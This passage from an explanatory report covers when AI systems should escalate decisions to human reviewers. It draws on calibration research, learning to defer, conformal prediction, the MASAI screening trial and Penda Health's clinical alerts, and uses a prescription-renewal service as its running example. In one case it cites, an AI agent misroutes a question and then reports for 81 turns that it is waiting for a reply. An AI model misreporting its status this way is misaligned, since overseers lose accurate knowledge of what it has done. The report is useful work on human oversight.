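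Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. In the main condition, the prompt included an accuracy figure for similar cases, such as "91% of applications were approved" among applicants with high credit scores. The researchers varied this figure to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Neither size nor developer predicted the threshold. GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano 91%, while the smaller of two Qwen models had a threshold of 56% and the larger one 81%. Swapping one of these models for another could drastically change a service's number of escalations, even if its instructions stayed the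 same.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and 27 points too high on some comments.

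Two of the models then got different instructions. The penalty for an error was now four times the penalty for an escalation, which sets the correct threshold at 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
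| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen unless it was also allowed to reason. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked answers that showed how to find the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in every test with the original wording, including tests on films, which were not in its training examples.

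When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training had therefore taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. A line of ordinary software can apply the rule by comparing a score with a threshold, but the service still has to estimate the model's accuracy from the outcomes of past cases.

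Developers have since released much stronger models, so these thresholds are dated. The tasks were simple yes-or-no choices with known costs, and in the loan and comment tasks an answer counted as correct if it matched what people had decided, even if those people were wrong. But closely related models differed, which is a good reason to measure a new model's escalation behaviour before relying on it.

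### Learning where people do better

A single threshold does not account for how a reviewer's skill varies between kinds of cases. A pharmacist, for example, may be excellent at spotting drug interactions but no better than the system at judging kidney results. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train the escalation rule to use these differences.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ideal rule for deferring to a person, which Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. If all errors are equally serious and consulting a person has no downside, the system should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the system. A separate model, the rejector, estimates whether that is so for each case. To train it, a developer needs past cases with the correct answer, the system's answer and the person's answer.

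Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe two main ways to train the rejector, the component that decides which cases go to a human. A developer can train the system and the rejector together, so that the system concentrates on the cases it will keep, or keep the system fixed and train only the rejector. A hospital that buys a commercial product will usually need the second method, because it cannot retrain the product.

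Most tests of these methods have used simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. The paper compared the standard method, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, with a new one that can also send the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output.

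| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| Standard learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer with optional guidance | 97.5% |

The standard method was no better than leaving everything to the AI. The new method was much more accurate and sent only 38% of cases to a radiologist. On two larger datasets, both methods beat the baselines and the new one did better, but for these datasets the researchers had to simulate the AI's answers and the effect of its guidance.

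The 97.5% is promising but uncertain, because the dataset is small and the figure is the best of many combinations of model and inputs. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into one imaginary reader. A real hospital would send cases to individual radiologists with different strengths.

A rejector given only the condition in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did as well as the best rejectors that had more information. If this holds elsewhere, a service could get much of the benefit from a simple table showing whether the human or the AI does better on each kind of case.

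Montreuil and colleagues extend the method to choose both the expert and the extra information to buy for them. Information is worth buying when the expected reduction in that expert's errors outweighs its cost. In the renewal service, a new blood test might help a pharmacist a lot with one drug and hardly at all with another.

Nalisnick and colleagues identify a limit that more data won't remove. People are often useful because they have information the system lacks. A pharmacist may remember that a patient mentioned trying to become pregnant, which would make some blood-pressure tablets dangerous. The rejector's only input is the patient's record, and the system's answer is fine for most patients with the same record, so the rejector leaves the case with the system. It can learn how useful the pharmacist's private knowledge is on average, but it cannot identify which patients she knows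 something about. A service can partly make up for this by letting pharmacists pull cases out of the automatic queue themselves.

### Conformal prediction

Learning to defer needs many examples of each expert's answers, and more training whenever the experts change. *Conformal prediction* avoids this by turning the system's output into a list of plausible answers. Suppose the renewal system can recommend renewing, changing the dose or refusing. The service would then:

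1. collect past requests with known answers, and score how unusual the correct answer looked to the system in each;
2. choose a cut-off that includes the correct answer in, say, 95% of those requests;
3. list every answer that falls within the cut-off for each new request;
4. accept the answer if only one is on the list, and otherwise send the request to a pharmacist.

The list will contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time if the old and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new drug or a newly connected hospital can break this condition by making the new requests differ from the old ones.

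*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) also uses such lists to choose among several experts. If the list contains two skin diseases, the case goes to whoever has been best at telling those two apart. On photographs of everyday objects and images of skin lesions, the method achieved similar accuracy to learning to defer with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. The skin lesion experts were simulated, so those results are weaker evidence about real dermatologists.

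The 95% guarantee covers all requests together, so the error rate can be higher among those the system handles alone. Of 1,000 requests, up to 50 could on average produce lists that omit the correct answer. If 600 requests produced lists with a single answer and all 50 failures were among them, 8.3% of the automatic decisions would be wrong. The service still has to measure the error rate among the requests it doesn't escalate.

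The method also doesn't account for costs unless someone chooses the percentage with them in mind. The list is sometimes empty, which can mean either that the case is highly ambiguous or that the system is extremely confident, depending on the scoring method. The designer has to check which it is before deciding where to send cases with empty lists.

### Triggers that confidence cannot replace

Some cases should go to a person, or at least stop, whatever the confidence score.

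| Trigger | Example in the renewal service | Why a high score is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A hospital starts reporting kidney results in different units | The service calibrated the score on other data |
| Missing data | The patient has no recent kidney test | The score may reflect patients for whom the missing test would have been normal |
| Conflict with a rule | The recommended dose is above the legal or clinical maximum | Being probably right does not give the system permission to break the rule |
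| Irreversible action | The system recommends stopping an epilepsy drug, which could cause a seizure | The score measures the chance of an error, not the harm |
| Request by the person affected | The patient asks to speak to a pharmacist | The patient may want an explanation or have something to add |

Ordinary software can check most of these before the system makes a recommendation. For example, it can use a list of the drugs and hospitals in the calibration data to stop a request that involves a new one. The list will not show when a hospital already on it changes its units of measurement, so the software also needs to check that each result falls within a plausible range.

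When data is missing, the system should often ask for it before handing the case to a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests clinical language models that can decide, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. Separating the last two options revealed differences between models that a single "don't answer" option had hidden. The cases were synthetic, and no clinically validated standard defined when a model should hand over, so the results cannot show which model a clinic should prefer. But the distinction is still useful. If a kidney test is missing, the renewal system can ask the patient to book one, as a pharmacist probably would.

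A fixed trigger for irreversible actions is safer than relying on the formula when the estimated error cost could be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also easier for staff to understand and check. When someone can estimate the cost, the formula can handle these actions without a special trigger by giving them a very high error cost.

Escalation triggers take up reviewers' time, and they help only if the reviewer can do something useful with the case. For example, having a pharmacist sign off on every unfamiliar drug does little for safety if the pharmacist knows nothing about the drug.

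### Choosing between one and two readers in the MASAI trial

The Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, is the best large test of an escalation rule in practice. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reading finds only 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings.

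In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Earlier studies of the same software supported this cut-off, finding that 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening were in examinations that scored 10. The score ranks examinations by risk and is not the probability that the system is right, but a ranking is enough to decide how many radiologists should read an examination if someone has measured how many cancers occur at each score.

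*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how the rule worked among 53,043 women in the AI group. The developer had set the scale so that about 10% of examinations would score 10, but only 7.2% did. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in this group, compared with 109,692 in the group without AI.

Several other triggers operated alongside the score:

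- When the AI gave no score, as happened for 368 examinations, two radiologists read the images as usual.
- Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, and did so for 3.8% of examinations.
- They could call a woman back for new images if the quality was poor.
- If a woman had reported a lump, they called her back unless the mammogram was safely normal.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read the examinations that got a single reader.

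The radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests. The AI flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that the human decision was important for avoiding unnecessary recalls. The two groups did have nearly the same number of false positives, 772 with AI and 765 without, but a radiologist's decision to dismiss a flag does not prove it was wrong.

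Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't alone show that the rule is safe. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

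Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 and 93 interval cancers under a headline about fewer missed cancers, but that difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, as the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The rule therefore saved a great deal of work without a large rise in interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish whether it reduced them.

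The trial cannot isolate the effect of the threshold because radiologists also saw the risk score and, for scores of 8 to 10, could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to make radiologists more alert on risky examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms on the others. Seeing the score may have countered the tendency to miss rare targets, because cancers were much more common among the examinations that scored 10. Something similar could happen in the renewal service, where 3.85% of all recommendations are wrong but pharmacists who review only the lower two bands would find an error in nearly 12% of cases.

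MASAI also doesn't show that a system can safely clear cases alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The results come from one AI product, one make of mammography machine and one group of 16 radiologists.

Even the same product can change between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%. This update made a single reading of examinations with lower scores look safer, but another could make it look less safe even if the rule remained "two radiologists for a score of 10".

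## Reviewer capacity, alerts and deadlines

At the current escalation threshold, pharmacists receive 300 renewal requests a day, and we have assumed so far that someone is free to review them. At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours. Suppose four pharmacists can each spend five hours a day on reviews. They can handle 240 requests, so the backlog grows by 60 a day.

### Sixty requests too many

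The managers have four obvious ways to deal with the excess.

| Option | What happens each day | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the 60 requests | The queue grows by 60 | Nothing goes out without the review it needs | Patients wait longer every week |
| Release them unreviewed | About three wrong renewals go out | Nobody waits | Some of those errors were avoidable |
| Add a fifth pharmacist | Reviews match average demand | Patients get a prompt answer and a review | Five more hours of pay, and no slack |
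| Narrow the service | Escalations fall to 240 | The remaining requests all get a review | Other patients have to go elsewhere |

Holding requests suits a temporary excess, such as the week after a public holiday, but it fails as a permanent policy. After 20 working days, 1,200 requests are waiting, which is five days' work for the whole team. If the pharmacists take the oldest first, the wait for a new request is then about five working days, rising to ten a month later.

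The figure of three wrong renewals assumes that the managers release requests from the 95% band. Reviewing those requests would still have left about 1.8 errors a day, because the pharmacists catch 60% of errors and add a few of their own, so releasing them adds about 1.2 errors a day. If the managers instead release whichever 60 requests remain at closing time, some will come from the 75% band and about seven will be wrong.

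A fifth pharmacist is barely worth the cost. If a review costs £2 and an error £100, as before, the 60 extra reviews cost £120 a day and prevent about £123 of harm. Five pharmacists would also have only enough capacity to meet average demand. A queue would still build up, because unfinished reviews from a busy day carry over, while spare time on a quiet day is lost.

Narrowing the service works best when a few drugs cause most of the escalations, because managers can then remove those drugs from the service and still serve most patients. But narrowing moves the work to the patients' own doctors, who may be busier than the pharmacists.

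The pharmacists may also speed up. They would have four minutes per request to clear 300 in 20 hours. The two bands contain 35 errors a day, so if hurrying lowered the catch rate from 60% to 50%, another 3.5 errors would get through. That is nearly three times as many as releasing 60 requests from the 95% band would add. Hurrying would be the worse choice even if the catch rate fell by only four percentage points, and nobody would notice the fall because the queue would still be empty every evening.

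### When a deadline passes

Each escalated request needs a deadline, and the natural one is the day the patient's tablets run out. A patient with one day's supply left should go ahead of someone with ten days' supply, regardless of who asked first. The managers also have to decide what happens if the deadline passes before a pharmacist reviews the request, because otherwise the outcome depends on whatever default a programmer chose.

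Suppose the system recommends renewal and is right with probability *p*. Releasing the request does harm if the recommendation is wrong. Holding it does harm if the recommendation is right, because a patient who should have had tablets goes without. Let *W* be the harm from a wrong renewal and *D* the harm from the missed tablets. Releasing is the better default when:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

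At 95% confidence, holding a request is worse than releasing it once *D* exceeds a nineteenth of *W*, or about £5 if a wrong renewal does £100 of harm. At 75%, *D* must exceed a third of *W*, or about £33. Missed tablets usually do more harm the longer the gap lasts, so a request worth holding on Monday may be worth releasing by Thursday. A request that breaks a rule, such as one for a dose above the legal maximum, should stay on hold regardless of this comparison.

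Often the service can do better than either by sending a week's tablets and keeping the request in the queue, so that the patient doesn't run out and any mistake lasts a week at most. This gives the system authority over a week's supply, so the managers should grant it drug by drug. For methotrexate, a week's supply may be a single dose that is dangerous if wrong, so a better default is to hold the order and have someone telephone the patient.

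The request should go to an on-call pharmacist early enough to be reviewed before any default takes effect. If nobody reviews it by the deadline, the record should show that. Logging it as approved would make it look as if pharmacists had checked cases they never saw.

A system that asks a person for help needs a limit on how long it waits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in a simulated software company that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent sent the question to someone else, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended. Checking that the right person had received the question would have exposed the mistake.

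The same paper analyses 95 failed runs of AI agents. In 31% of them, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample contained only failures, so it cannot show how often a flag prevents one. The 31% figure also relies on annotations by a language model.

### When the requests arrive together

Reviewer capacity must cover surges as well as average days, because a single cause can trigger many escalations at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation first. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who answer the cars' requests. According to Waymo's *Autonomously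 navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

The wait did harm because the cars were stopped in the road. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, who had the most urgent need to move a car.

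Waymo then had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later announced a software update to give the cars more context about regional power cuts. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. Clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

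The renewal service could face a similar surge. If a large hospital changes the units in its kidney results, 400 requests might trigger the rule for unfamiliar input in one morning. Reviewing them one at a time would take 33 hours. But they all have the same cause, which one pharmacist could confirm by calling the laboratory. The software should group escalations that share a cause and show the pharmacist the group before the individual requests.

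### Building capacity into the escalation rule

The threshold formula compares the benefit of a review with its cost, but it does not account for how many reviews the pharmacists can do. One remedy is to review requests in order of benefit until time runs out. At the service's catch and false correction rates, reviewing a request prevents an average of 0.1425 errors in the 75% band and 0.0205 in the 95% band. The pharmacists should therefore review all 100 requests in the 75% band and 140 of the 200 in the 95% band. That leaves about 21.4 errors a day, compared with 23.8 if they review a random 240 of the 300 and release the rest. If review times vary, the ranking should use benefit per minute.

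The managers could instead raise *r*, the cost of a review in the formula, until the escalations fit the time available. The higher value accounts for the fact that five minutes spent on one request can't be spent on another. In this example, though, raising *r* from 0.02 to just above 0.0205 removes all 200 requests in the 95% band from escalation at once and leaves the pharmacists idle for more than half of their review time. The service needs finer confidence scores or a second criterion, such as how soon the tablets run out, to choose among requests with the same score.

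Requests also arrive throughout the day, so nobody can rank them all in the morning. The software could collect them for a few hours and then sort them, or raise *r* as the queue grows. Researchers have developed algorithms for related problems. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, describe earlier work by Reid and colleagues that treats deferral to one expert as a learning problem with a fixed budget. Their own method instead reduces the number of expert answers a developer has to collect to train the rule. Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PLACO*, choose which people to consult on each case to limit the expense.

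### Similar accuracy, different workloads

The choice of AI system also affects reviewers' workload. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, estimated how much human review 16 systems would need to reach the same reliability. The systems answered questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence in its answers, and those with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician.

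Let *c* be the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the accuracy of those answers, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that the clinicians get right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The researchers assumed that *h* was 90%. They used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review, then tested it on the other half. An arrangement qualified at a target of 76% only if its lower confidence bound was at least 76%. The table compares two of the systems. The formula gives the accuracy of the unreviewed answers.

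| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the unreviewed answers | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest *h* at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differ by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review. With 1,000 cases a day and five minutes per review, GPT-5.4 requires 33 hours of review a day and Sonnet 5 requires 25. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so clinicians see more of the errors and fewer of the correct answers.

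The size of the gap depends partly on where the available thresholds fall. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, but Qwen needed clinicians to review 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Buyers should therefore compare systems at several targets.

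A target of 76% is also low for decisions about patients. Clinicians would have to review more than 90% of cases to reach 85% with any of the systems, and no system could exceed 90% because the analysis assumed that clinicians get at most 90% of cases right. No clinicians reviewed cases for this analysis, and *h* stayed the same regardless of how many cases arrived. In a real service, *h* could fall as the queue grows, and GPT-5.4 can tolerate a smaller drop than Sonnet 5.

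### How Penda Health designed its alerts

A pharmacist with a review queue has time set aside for it, but an alert interrupts someone who is already busy. Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore them, including the important ones. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, faced this problem when it built AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in detail.

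Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a one-year internship. In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, clinical officers clicked a button to ask a language model for feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 visits and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

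Penda released a redesigned version in January 2025. It runs in the background and returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns, and shows a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. The green tick is needed because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

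Penda took several attempts to decide when to run the check. It first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Running the check too early is also a problem, because it flags problems in unfinished notes. Penda settled on running it when the clinician leaves one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication.

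This choice caused a fault that Penda found in testing. A red alert about an earlier field could appear while the clinician was typing in the next one. Clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the current field, so the software checked the half-written entry and could raise another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Engineers fixed this by stopping these clicks from starting a check.

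Penda set the alert thresholds mainly by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because later decisions depend on them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required a drastic change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It also stopped the tool from suggesting tests that its clinics could not perform.

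Once many clinicians were using the tool at once, feedback arrived too late to be useful, so engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response below three seconds. For the same reason, Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason for longer.

### What happened in the clinics

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Within each clinic, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. Independent physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

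In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, which was not a significant difference. About 60% of patients gave no answer, and the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

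OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could bias the result. But the raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so part of the measured improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

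In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only the AI group could see the alerts. Penda then introduced coaching, appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The fall in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

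Alerts about the diagnosis tracked the risk of error better than alerts about the choice of tests. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green, so a green tick did not mean that the diagnosis was right. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. On this evidence, those alerts took up attention without identifying the riskier visits.

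Acting on alerts also takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If each of Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits took 3.4 minutes longer, the clinics would need about 57 extra clinician-hours a day, more than twice what the renewal service needs for all its reviews.

A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested whether patients benefit. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but the data were compatible with anything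 from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Median visit length was 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool does not always take as much time as the first study suggested.

Individual patients may still have benefited. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her identify a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. In the earlier study, an infant died after a visit in which the software had raised several red alerts about low oxygen. Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible.

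Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. False alarms cannot explain most of the cases in which clinicians did not follow the advice fully. Part of the reason may be that the trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study had coaching and comparisons with colleagues. Clinicians may also have lacked the time, the drugs or the confidence to change course, but the trial did not test these explanations.

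## Designing the review so that the person checks

A pharmacist can receive the right requests and have enough time for each, but still approve them without looking closely. Training is a weak remedy, since the physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Designers have tried changing when reviewers see the advice, what appears beside it and what happens to reviewers afterwards. Many of these measures make reviewers more suspicious of all advice, so they catch more errors but also reject more good recommendations.

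### Why a higher catch rate can mean more mistakes

The renewal service sends its pharmacists 300 requests a day, 35 with a wrong recommendation and 265 with a correct one. Suppose a new screen makes pharmacists answer several questions before they can approve a request, and this raises their catch rate from 60% to 80% and their false correction rate from 1% to 5%.

| Invented counts for one day | Old screen | New screen |
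|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 21 | 28 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 14 | 7 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Mistakes in total | 16.7 | 20.3 |

The new screen halves the number of missed errors but also leads reviewers to reject more correct recommendations. Patients end up worse off because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, the same two changes would reduce mistakes, so a measure that does well in such an experiment can still harm patients in the service.

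### Steps that make people think before accepting

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on AI advice. In the study, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation and picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

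Some versions of the screen showed the suggestion immediately. Others made participants answer before seeing it, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

| | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
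| Correct over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers after a wrong suggestion but barely changed the overall score. The averages imply that when the suggestion was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. This drop may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing reduces mistakes only where the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The renewal system is wrong that often only in its lowest confidence band.

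The three forcing steps did about equally well, so a service could choose the one that takes the least staff time. A 30-second wait on each of 300 requests a day would take two and a half hours of pharmacists' time. Participants found the forcing screens more complex. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among participants with a low need for cognition.

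Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the five contained a planted error, such as a missing or misplaced step. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would change if a step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

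People who examined assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted them most often. This was the only clear difference in over-reliance, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. After adjustment for the task and participants' traits, the result for assumptions reversed, and that group's odds of an accurate judgement were less than half the control group's. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise, but their data do not establish that it works better than no exercise. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so asking reviewers which design they prefer may lead to the wrong choice.

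### Judging before seeing the advice

In a clinic, many people would try the forcing step of asking the reviewer for her own answer before showing her the advice. This gives her something to compare with the advice and keeps it from influencing her first reading of the case. But people tend to keep their first answer, as the dermatologists described earlier did, even when the advice is right.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians working through written cases. A customised GPT-4 analysed each case either before or after the physician did. It then summarised where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

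| | Physician first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| All three of the physician's diagnoses also in the AI's list | 48% | 3% |

Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference in overall score between seeing the AI's view before and after judging the case could be due to chance, but physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so its advice was usually good, and keeping one's own answer instead usually lowered the score. The trial included no planted errors, so it measures how much good advice people fail to use when they judge first, but it cannot show how many bad recommendations they would have caught.

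The last row of the table, from a sample of 58 cases, shows a design fault. When the physician went first, the software received her answer along with the case, and its "independent" list often repeated her diagnoses, so it was worth little as a second opinion. The renewal system should therefore finish and store its recommendation before it receives anything from the pharmacist.

Making a full decision unaided on every request would also take most of the time the system is meant to save. The service could instead have the pharmacist enter one fact before it shows the recommendation, such as whether the latest kidney result is recent and normal. This takes little time and makes her open the record, although nobody has shown that it works as well as a complete first judgement.

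### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations meant to show the reviewer where the system went wrong can make its wrong advice more convincing. According to a review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in incorrect recommendations. A meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute (2026) cite in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

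Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some conditions. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which they did so only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, found a similar pattern with explanations that show which features of a case influenced the AI. These reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, where people need help most.

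An explanation is useful when it makes the AI's claim quicker to check. The statement "Kidney function is stable" gives a pharmacist nothing to test, but if the AI adds two dated results and a link to the laboratory report, she can confirm or reject the claim in ten seconds. When there is no quick way to check, as with a complicated diagnosis, a longer explanation mostly gives the reviewer more to read.

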